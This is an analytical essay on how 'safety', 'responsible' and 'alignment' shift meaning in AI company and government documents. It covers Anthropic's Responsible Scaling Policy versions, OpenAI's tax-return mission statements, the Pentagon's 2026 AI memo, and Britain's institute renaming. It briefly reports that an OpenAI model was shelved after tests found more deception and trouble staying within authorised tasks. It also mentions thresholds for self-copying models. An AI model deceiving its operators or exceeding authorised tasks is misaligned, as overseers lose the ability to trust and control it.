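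A critic can share their baseline but explain the change differently. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, responded to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 96 experts. Dobbe complains that the report defines the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of harmful outputs, when safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures. An accurate face-recognition program can help someone persecute a minority, and an inaccurate weather model can be safe to use in aviation because pilots are trained for sudden weather changes.

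Yet Dobbe mainly attributes the narrow definition to habit. Computer scientists and software engineers dominate the field and use the concepts they know, and good safety practices for new technologies have often taken decades to develop. He says large companies would benefit from one-size-fits-all standards for certifying general-purpose AI, but he doesn't use that benefit to explain the definition's origin.

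Creep and co-option could both be real, since creep mostly concerns which harms count and co-option mostly concerns how much proof a developer must give. A company might consider more kinds of harm than engineers did in the 1970s and prove less about each of them. The two papers also disagree about whether extending safety cases to existential risk is good. Fearnley and Habli see an opportunity for developers to state their assumptions more clearly, while Khlaaf and West see a sound method losing its content.

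### Selection without design

People can also benefit from a change of meaning that none of them sought. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) describe how researchers could benefit in the same way from a change in scientific methods. Across 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, average statistical power (a study's chance of detecting an effect that really exists) was only 24% for small effects, and it had not improved despite decades of complaints. Low-powered studies are cheap to run, and a researcher who runs enough of them will find something publishable by luck.

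Smaldino and McElreath then built a computer model of competing laboratories in which nobody cheats. Laboratories that publish more produce more students, who use their teachers' methods when they start their own laboratories. Methods get worse and false findings multiply, with "no conscious strategizing" by anyone. The process requires that methods vary, that the variation affect who succeeds, and that newcomers copy the successful. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* applies the same point to careers, where a bottleneck in hiring and promotion is enough if it favors people who score well on exploitable measures.

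The uses of a word can meet the same conditions. Organisations mean different things by "safety", some meanings bring more money, more staff or lighter rules than others, and new employees pick up the meaning they find at work. Suppose that half the teams in a field use a strict sense and half use a loose one that is easier to satisfy. If the loose group grows by 10% a year while the strict group stays the same size, teams using the loose sense make up 72% of the field after ten years and 87% after twenty, even though no team has changed its definition.

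This remains a hypothesis about "safety", and evidence from other words is ambiguous. Smaldino and McElreath cite a count showing that "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 25 times as frequent in biomedical abstracts between 1974 and 2014. Selection could explain the increase, but so could thousands of individual scientists deciding to make their work sound more exciting.

### What each account predicts

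Selection without design is a kind of drift because nobody plans the change, but unlike concept creep, it depends on rewards. The predictions below use "co-option" to mean strategic redefinition, the version that requires a purpose.

| | Concept creep | Strategic redefinition | Selection without design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The meaning widens over years, as new harms appear or people become more sensitive to them | The meaning changes shortly before a release, contract or rule that depends on it | The meaning changes some time after the rewards do, as favoured users multiply |
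| Announcement | Usually none, because few people notice | None, or a "clarification" of what the word really means | None, because nobody has decided anything |
| Direction | Outward and downward | Whichever way helps the speaker, perhaps wider for one audience and narrower for another | Whichever way brings rewards, so it may differ between countries or funders |
| Private and public statements | They agree | They differ, or private ones discuss what the word will gain | They agree, because users are sincere |
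| When the word loses favour | People go on discussing the same harms, under this name or another | The organisation soon moves the same activities under another admired word | Existing users mostly keep the word while newcomers avoid it, so it fades slowly |

The direction of a change in meaning is a useful test of creep because creep only broadens a concept. As *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* explains, a concept that starts to exclude milder cases has contracted, by Haslam's definition, and has not crept. If a company that used to count insults and bias as safety problems later counts only catastrophes, the change needs another explanation.

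Khlaaf and West rely largely on evidence that organisations benefit from the new meanings. This evidence can't distinguish deliberate redefinition from gradual selection, because under either account we would expect the surviving meaning to suit the organisations that use it. If that outcome is 90% likely under both, observing it doesn't change the odds between them.

Counting words has a similar limit. In *Evolutionary forces in language change*, Ahern and colleagues (2016) borrowed a method from population genetics to test whether one form of a word replaced another by chance or because speakers preferred it. They call the chance process "drift", a narrower use of the term than the one here. Such a test might rule out chance, but it wouldn't show whether the change was planned, because people can come to prefer a usage either way. To identify planning, *Challenges in detecting evolutionary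 forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018) points to other evidence, such as knowledge of what a language-planning authority has done. The nearest equivalent in an AI company would be the emails and minutes in which staff decided what to call a policy.

Dated private records are the best evidence of strategy, especially if they come from before the change and mention what the word would bring. Their absence proves much less, because companies seldom publish such records, and a purpose that the speaker hasn't noticed, which Stevenson allowed for, would leave none. Following the same people over time would help to identify selection, because under selection newcomers would replace the old users, whereas under the other accounts individuals would change how they speak. Creep should also affect people who have nothing to gain, so including them as a comparison would help to identify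 it.

When a word loses favour, an organisation's response can help show why it used the word. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Any organisation that used "safety" mainly because people approved of the word then had a reason to drop it in Washington. Dropping it would not prove that the earlier use was strategic, because sincere people also rename their work to protect it from a hostile government. It matters more whether the organisation keeps its safety tests and limits on release after changing the name.

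Deliberate redefinition and gradual drift can also both occur in the same case, among different people. Smaldino and McElreath note that cheaters may invent a way to exploit a measure of success, and that the method then spreads because it works. One company might likewise redefine "safety" to get a product released, and others might adopt its definition in good faith because regulators had accepted it. Only the first company's records would contain a plan.

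## Company documents: responsible scaling and OpenAI's mission statement

Company documents are dated, so anyone can compare successive versions, though they rarely show what their writers privately intended. Anthropic has kept the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" (RSP) since September 2023 but has changed much of the policy's content. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has left a shorter record in the mission statements on its tax returns.

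### The promise of 2023

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) ties a developer's precautions to what its models can do. Anthropic (2023) modelled its levels loosely on the American biosafety levels, which set rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) showed early signs of dangerous abilities and needed modest precautions. ASL-3 required much stronger precautions. It covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

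In the policy, Anthropic also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its precautions. It separately promised to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded the measures in place to contain it, such as protection against theft.

Anthropic measured risk against a baseline that included search engines and textbooks, so a model's level could fall if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from this baseline, with the stated aim of avoiding a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote that it would not be acceptable to release something that posed a catastrophic risk just because a rival had done so.

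The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reads the first version the same way. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before the next level. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints", but it also kept the right to change them, writing in 2023 that it would update the document periodically and follow a formal process for modifying the levels.

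### The dispute over the name

The name "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) came from ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. It described an RSP as a statement of which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve.

Some critics objected in 2023 that the term "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling can be responsible, much as "humane trapping policy" assumes that trapping can be humane. They proposed "conditional pause commitments" instead, which describes what the developer has promised to do. Siméon Campos, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), argued that the policies left their risk thresholds vague, and that a developer who hasn't said how much risk it will accept isn't entitled to the word "responsible".

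Others thought the contents mattered more than the title. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that a good RSP is already a kind of pause, because it states what triggers the pause and the conditions for starting again. On that view, the critics were asking for something they already had under another name.

OpenAI avoided the phrase for a different reason. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it called its own plan a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" and explained that capabilities can rise dramatically without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. This was an objection only to the word "scaling", and it didn't apply to Anthropic's use of the word, which Anthropic had stipulated covered algorithmic improvements as well as computing power. "Risk-informed" claims less than "responsible",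 since a developer can know all about a risk and go ahead anyway.

Hubinger's side had the better argument as long as the contents stayed the same, but the choice of name began to matter once they changed. If a company publishes "conditional pause commitments" and then withdraws most of its commitment to pause, the title no longer fits the document well, whereas "Responsible Scaling Policy" fits almost any contents that the company thinks responsible.

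### The changes before version 3.0

The early revisions mostly replaced detailed requirements with general ones. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make a case that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and used "ASL" only for sets of safeguards rather than for both safeguards and models. In version 2.1 (March 2025), it dropped its promise to define the evaluations for each level before building models at the level below.

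Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the central promise. It opens by describing itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which is close to the safety-science definition. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic said it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

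Version 2.2 made a narrower change. Previously, the only thieves that the ASL-3 security standard did not require Anthropic to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May 2025, the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into use later that month. Loosening a standard just before having to meet it is what one would expect from a company engaged in strategic redefinition.

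There is also an innocent explanation. Companies often don't learn which parts of a standard matter until they are about to apply it. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards by tricking it than by having an employee steal it. It recorded the change and the argument in the policy's changelog, so readers could check the reasoning. But few people who heard that a model had "ASL-3 protections" would have looked up which kinds of thieves those protections covered.

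### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The wording on pausing shows how far it had moved.

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic undertook |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | To pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept risks below acceptable levels |
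| 3.0 | February 2026 | To delay as needed in two situations, both defined by where its competitors stand |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, with a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are demanding. For example, the developer of a model that could greatly speed up AI research should make a strong argument that the model will not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

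An appendix lists two cases in which Anthropic will still delay. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until it can too.

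This leaves out the most likely problem. Suppose Anthropic and a rival are each a few months from a highly capable model, the rival's safeguards are poor, and Anthropic can't show that its own model is safe enough. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to pause, and the footnote on competitors ruled out using the rival as an excuse not to. Under version 3.0, neither situation in the appendix applies, so Anthropic may continue.

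However, if Anthropic justifies continuing by citing marginal risk, meaning how little its own systems add to the danger that others already create, it must publish that analysis. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve. Marginal reasoning can permit a lot. If rivals had already created a 10% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's model raised it to 10.5%, the increase would look small by comparison, yet hardly anyone would accept a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from a single product judged on its own.

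Version 3.0 also stopped listing the controls that future models would need. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make. It still uses "ASL" for the safeguards on its existing models.

### Two definitions that moved

The meaning of "catastrophic risk" changed as well. In 2023 Anthropic defined it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. In version 3.0 the phrase refers generally to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An accident that killed 5,000 people would clearly meet the old definition, but it is doubtful whether it would meet the new one.

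Anthropic says that it uses the phrase "in its plain meaning", which recalls the "true meaning" that Stevenson treated as a common sign of persuasive definition. Few people would say that 5,000 deaths fall outside the plain meaning of "catastrophic". The change is also the opposite of concept creep, because the concept has lost its milder cases. Anthropic said it avoided statutory definitions because laws such as California's SB 53 set their own thresholds, which it handles in separate compliance documents. That explains why the policy doesn't copy the statute, but not why Anthropic dropped its own figures.

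The practical effect is less clear. The new policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons don't depend on the number of deaths, and a model that could help an amateur make such weapons would meet them under either definition. The change would matter most for harms that nobody had listed in advance.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. In version 2.2, one such threshold was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced it with the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers asked whether that meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified progress.

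Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) refined the threshold again. If AI progress would slow to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back up to the old ninefold gain, then the tools have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold gains also multiply to nine. But the overall pace is no faster than before, so this does not count as a "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to catch runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. A company would also meet the threshold if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost.

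These revisions matter because a model that crosses the threshold is "highly capable", a label that triggers both the promises to delay and compulsory outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. Whoever defines "highly capable" therefore decides when the promises apply. The repeated edits look more like trouble with measurement than an attempt to hide the result, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, the company replaced the threshold around the time it was finding it hard to say that its models were below it.

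### What version 3.0 added

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on. It calls them ambitious but achievable, and says that they are "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as complete in October 2026, nearly three months early. The company had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September.

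Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain how dangerous the covered models are, which safeguards they have, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, it must say so even when its own share of the industry's risk is small. This guards against the marginal reasoning described above by keeping the absolute risk in public view. Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine a report when it covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions.

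Later versions tightened parts of this and loosened others. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped promising to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that report to at least 200 employees, and other staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version.

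Together, the additions give outsiders more information about the risks Anthropic runs but commit the company less firmly to avoiding them. The 2026 policy is therefore better for readers who mainly wanted information and worse for those who wanted a guarantee that Anthropic would stop.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its models had come near some thresholds without clearly crossing them. For instance, they passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and newer models arrived before such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic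 cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Doing so would have been a clear case of strategic redefinition, keeping the levels' reassuring names while weakening their requirements. Anthropic said that it chose to change the commitment openly instead. That counts in its favour, though this is the company's own account, published after it made the choice.

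The critics objected mainly to substance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained, among other grievances, that the new policy drops Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that Anthropic's separate compliance framework, written to satisfy the law, has no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He also listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and putting strong biological safeguards on its models.

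Amodei's list is evidence that the company cares about safety, but it doesn't answer Calvin's point about the policy, because a commitment to pause was supposed to remove flexibility. Anthropic's better reply, in version 3.0 itself, is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. That depends on facts nobody has established, including how much rivals would slow down if Anthropic did and how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier improves their behaviour. Anthropic also knew about competitors in 2023, when it drew the opposite conclusion.

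### Whether an announced change can be a persuasive definition

Anthropic does fairly well on the first two of the four questions for judging a redefinition. It announced the change, and version 3.0 states near the beginning that the previous policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did. It also argued for the change at length. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy's thresholds had changed since the last report.

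However, Anthropic's blog post about version 3.0 never uses the word "pause" or mentions the new meaning of "catastrophic risk". It describes the old policy as a set of if-then rules for adding safeguards, and the new one as containing "more realistic unilateral commitments". Someone who read only the post would learn that the policy had become more flexible but could easily miss that Anthropic had withdrawn a general promise to stop. On its page of past versions, Anthropic provides redlines, which mark every change in the text, for several minor revisions but not for version 3.0.

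The old sense still partly has a name, because the standards that Anthropic once applied to itself remain as "industry-wide recommendations". But ARC Evals had used "RSP" for a policy under which a developer would stop in stated conditions, and no common term has replaced it. The last question, whether the speaker honours commitments made under the old sense, is the hardest for Anthropic. It had reserved the right to revise the policy, so it broke no rule by doing so. But people who joined the company or praised it because of the promise to pause may still feel that the promise was worth less than it seemed, because Anthropic could withdraw it before it became hard to keep.

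Revising a named policy does not in itself redefine the words in its name, but Anthropic has also changed how it uses "responsible". In 2023, a responsible developer stopped when its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In version 3.0, Anthropic warns that if a developer pauses while others press on, "responsible developers" would lose their ability to do safety research, so responsibility here seems to involve staying at the frontier. This change fits Stevenson's account of persuasive definition.

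Yet Anthropic argued openly for this new idea of responsibility, and Walton's defence of persuasive definition covers arguments of that kind. Probably only careful readers took in the argument, while everyone else just saw the policy's name, and the effect on this second group may matter more. GovAI observes that frameworks like the RSP have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and legislators who hear that a company has a "Responsible Scaling Policy" may have the 2023 version in mind.

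On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and to improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. So Anthropic held back nine months after withdrawing its general promise to do so, even though its policy still allowed it to go ahead in many circumstances.

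*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says that the field must slow down. The two statements are consistent if "pausing" means that everyone stops indefinitely and "slowing" means that one company waits six weeks. But in 2023 Anthropic used "pause" for something much closer to the six weeks, a halt that would last until the safeguards caught up. The six-week delay shows that the company's concern for safety can affect its schedule. It doesn't restore the earlier promise, because people can't rely on a voluntary delay before the company chooses it, as they can on a promise.

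### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI's documents show a simpler kind of change, in which a word disappears. American non-profits describe their mission on a tax return each year, and the authorities can compare that description with what the organisation does. The programmer Simon Willison collected the wording from OpenAI's returns in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026).

| Tax year | OpenAI's stated mission |
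|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build "safe AI technology"; share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the passage on working in a larger community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity; the company itself will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
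| 2022–2023 | The same, except that the AI now "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

OpenAI's tax returns show that "safely" entered its mission statement in the return for 2022 and stayed for two years. "Safe" had been there since 2016. The 2024 edit removed both words, along with "responsibly". Press accounts disagree about when "safely" first appeared, perhaps partly because they treat the two words as one and partly because a return is dated later than the tax year it covers.

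Headlines about "safely" therefore understate the change, because OpenAI dropped both an eight-year-old reference to safety and the clause about financial return, which had given outsiders something more definite to hold the organisation to. They also overstate it, because the remaining sentence was not new. It had been in OpenAI's Charter since April 2018, with only the addition of a definition of artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

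In the Charter, commitments to safety follow the sentence. OpenAI says it will try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI, commits itself to safety research, and promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first and to help it instead. On the tax return, the sentence appears without any of these commitments. OpenAI could fairly say that it had only brought the return into line with its best-known statement of purpose, but a critic could fairly reply that it chose the one sentence that doesn't mention safety.

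Dropping a word has nearly the opposite effect from redefining it. Redefining "safe" keeps the approval the word attracts, while deleting it gives up that approval, at least in that document, and leaves a gap that anyone can find by searching. The omission of "safely" from OpenAI's 2024 return won't mislead anyone about what the word means. If OpenAI had kept the word and begun to use it for any product that passed its own tests, hardly anyone would have noticed.

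A deletion can still mislead if readers supply the missing word. Many people would assume that an AI which "benefits all of humanity" must be reasonably safe. If OpenAI later called a dangerous system beneficial because its profits were large and widely shared, it would be redefining "benefits", and the earlier deletion would have made that easier. The returns contain no sign of this, and they don't show why OpenAI made the deletion. A clause disclaiming financial return might have looked awkward before the 2025 restructuring of OpenAI's for-profit business, but a wish to tidy the statement would also explain the edit. Counts of "safety" on OpenAI's website can help show whether the company was using the word less elsewhere, and its internal emails about "open" are better evidence of how its founders thought about such words.

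### A definition that stopped a release

In September 2026 OpenAI applied a standard that made things harder for itself, whereas persuasive definitions usually make things easier for the speaker. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

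"Alignment" in this case seems to have meant honesty and following instructions, which is narrower than the usual explanation for newspaper readers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, defines alignment as how well a model both follows a user's instructions and intentions and adheres to human values and ethics. The two can conflict, as when a user wants help with a fraud. Passing OpenAI's reported tests would have shown that a model obeyed the people entitled to direct it and didn't deceive them, but not whether those people wanted anything good.

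The case shows that "alignment" had enough content at OpenAI for a valuable product to fail to qualify as aligned. The company evidently had a test that its model could fail, and it acted on the failure. If it had used the word only to express approval, it could have loosened the test or called the model aligned because of some other score.

Holding back the model is weaker evidence that OpenAI's standard was high enough. OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them and decided what counted as falling short, so a model can pass them and still pose an unacceptable risk. The sacrifice was also limited, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Nolan reports that when Anthropic announced its own delay two weeks later, its shares rose by roughly 7% at the opening of trading. The rise doesn't show why investors bought, but a company that holds back a model may gain in reputation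 some of what it loses in sales.

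## Government documents: renamed institutes and the Pentagon's "responsible AI"

Since early 2025, the American and British governments have both written new meanings of terms like "responsible" into their contracts or the names of public bodies. Other people then have to work with those meanings, whereas a company that changes its own definition mostly binds itself.

### "Responsible AI" at the Pentagon, 2022 and 2026

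In June 2022, the US Department of Defense published its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan for carrying out five ethical principles the department had adopted two years earlier. Under those principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Strategy describes trust as the goal, on the grounds that troops won't make good use of a system they don't trust.

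On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, secretary of what the administration now calls the Department of War, signed a six-page memorandum setting out a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). One section has the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI' at the DoW", followed by the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

In that section Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with their ability to answer truthfully. He also told the department to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He gave its digital and AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a main criterion for buying models. Officials had 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Existing AI guidance had to conform to these directives.

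Few of the earlier principles have a close counterpart in the new strategy.

| Principle | What the department asked for in 2022 | Nearest counterpart in the 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and stay answerable for what AI does | A single accountable leader for each of seven priority projects, with monthly progress reports |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias | Benchmarks for objectivity and a ban on ideological "tuning" |
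| Traceable | Staff understand the system and can audit its data and methods | Enough documentation for outside firms to connect their own components |
| Reliable | Defined uses, with testing for those uses throughout the system's life | Removal of "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification |
| Governable | The ability to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off | None |

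Even the closest match, on bias, is loose. Suppose a face-matching program misidentifies women more often than men. In 2022 that was plainly a bias to reduce. Under the 2026 strategy, the program might fail an objectivity benchmark, since a wrong match is untrue. But an engineer who adjusts it to treat the sexes equally might also wonder whether that counts as ideological tuning.

"Any lawful use" replaces a judgment about care with a test of legality. Most people expect more than that from a responsible person. A doctor may lawfully prescribe a drug she has hardly read about, but nobody would call her responsible for it. The reading in Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) is that AI now has to meet only the legal standard for force in general, with no higher standard for autonomous systems. Defense One adds that Hegseth did not explicitly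 rescind the department's preference for human control, so commanders may interpret their duties differently. (The department's directive on autonomous weapons actually asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which was already a flexible phrase.)

A decent argument for the legal test is that voters can replace a government and courts can restrain it, whereas nobody elected the companies that write usage policies. But Hegseth doesn't make that argument in the memorandum. He moves from diversity programmes to usage limits with the word "also", as though the same objection applied to both.

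Elsewhere Hegseth writes that, for the department, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is nearly the opposite of a persuasive definition, because he admits that the department may get less alignment in exchange for speed. A more evasive official would have called the hastily deployed models "aligned". He doesn't say whom the models would be imperfectly aligned with. A model that refuses a lawful order because its maker forbids the task is well aligned with the maker and badly aligned with the department. The new contract terms address that problem, but not the problem of a model that deceives its operators, which is harder to catch when people are in a hurry.

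### Applying Stevenson's definition

Stevenson's account begins with a word or phrase that people already approve of. In 2022 "responsible AI" had that approval, at least among the officials who put it in the title of their strategy. It is less clear that their successors approved. Hegseth puts the phrase in quotation marks, and Defense One interprets this as casting suspicion on the whole idea.

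A persuasive definition must also change the term's descriptive content, and here the evidence is strong. The same department used the same phrase in two official strategies less than four years apart, and the second omits most of what the first asked for under it. The word "clarifying" also fits a redefinition because, like "true" in Stevenson's examples, it implies that the new meaning was there all along.

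The heading leaves unclear whether "responsible AI" is still a term of approval. Hegseth may mean that responsible AI is a good thing that people had misunderstood, and that it really consists of truthful models without suppliers' restrictions. That would be a persuasive definition. Or he may be dismissing responsible AI itself as utopian, which would lower the phrase's standing, as in Stevenson's quasi-definition. The rest of the memorandum doesn't settle the question, because he never uses the phrase again.

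The change in meaning must also cause the change in attitude. That is doubtful for Hegseth's allies, who disliked diversity programmes and restrictions on AI well before January 2026. They resemble the people in Stevenson's example who disapproved of Germany before they called it "fascist". The new definition is more likely to change the attitude of a procurement officer with no strong views, who has a duty to buy responsible AI and now learns that restrictions count against a supplier.

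The Pentagon is the clearest case of a government changing what one of the three terms covers, though it is less certain that the government kept the term's favourable connotation. The change was also public, as Hegseth gave reasons for speed and anyone could compare the two strategies. Walton's defence of open persuasion applies to part of what Hegseth did, but it applies poorly to the order on usage limits, for which he gave almost no reasons.

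### The dispute with Anthropic

The new contract language soon conflicted with Anthropic's terms. Anthropic had loosened them for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term, and on 26 February Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

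A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

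Hegseth hardly needed the word "responsible" in this dispute. Stevenson tests whether a speaker relies on a word's approving force by asking whether another label would do just as well. Hegseth could have headed that section "Contract terms" and made the same demand of Amodei, with the same power to stop buying from Anthropic. The redefinition may have helped the policy look principled, but the department used its purchasing powers to exclude Anthropic.

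The pejorative label "supply chain risk" mattered more. Many people would take it to mean a supplier who might sabotage a system or let a foreign state into it, so applying it to a company that had refused a contract term looks like another persuasive definition. The majority of the court disagreed, at least about the law. It thought the department had "ample support" for finding a risk of the kind that the 2018 procurement security statute covers.

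### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

Britain's AI Safety Institute tests advanced models for the government. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. "Safety" and "security" overlap in ordinary speech, but the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, distinguishes them in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Safety concerns harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. An aircraft with a cracked wing is unsafe even if nobody intends to attack it. The group compared focusing only on misuse to worrying only about who is flying an aircraft and ignoring its condition.

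Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) said in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise said that its focus "from the start has been on security".

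The institute's founding aims were broader. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for its early evaluations:

- abilities that could help malicious people, such as those relevant to cybercrime and weapons
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, psychological effects, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
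- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of human control

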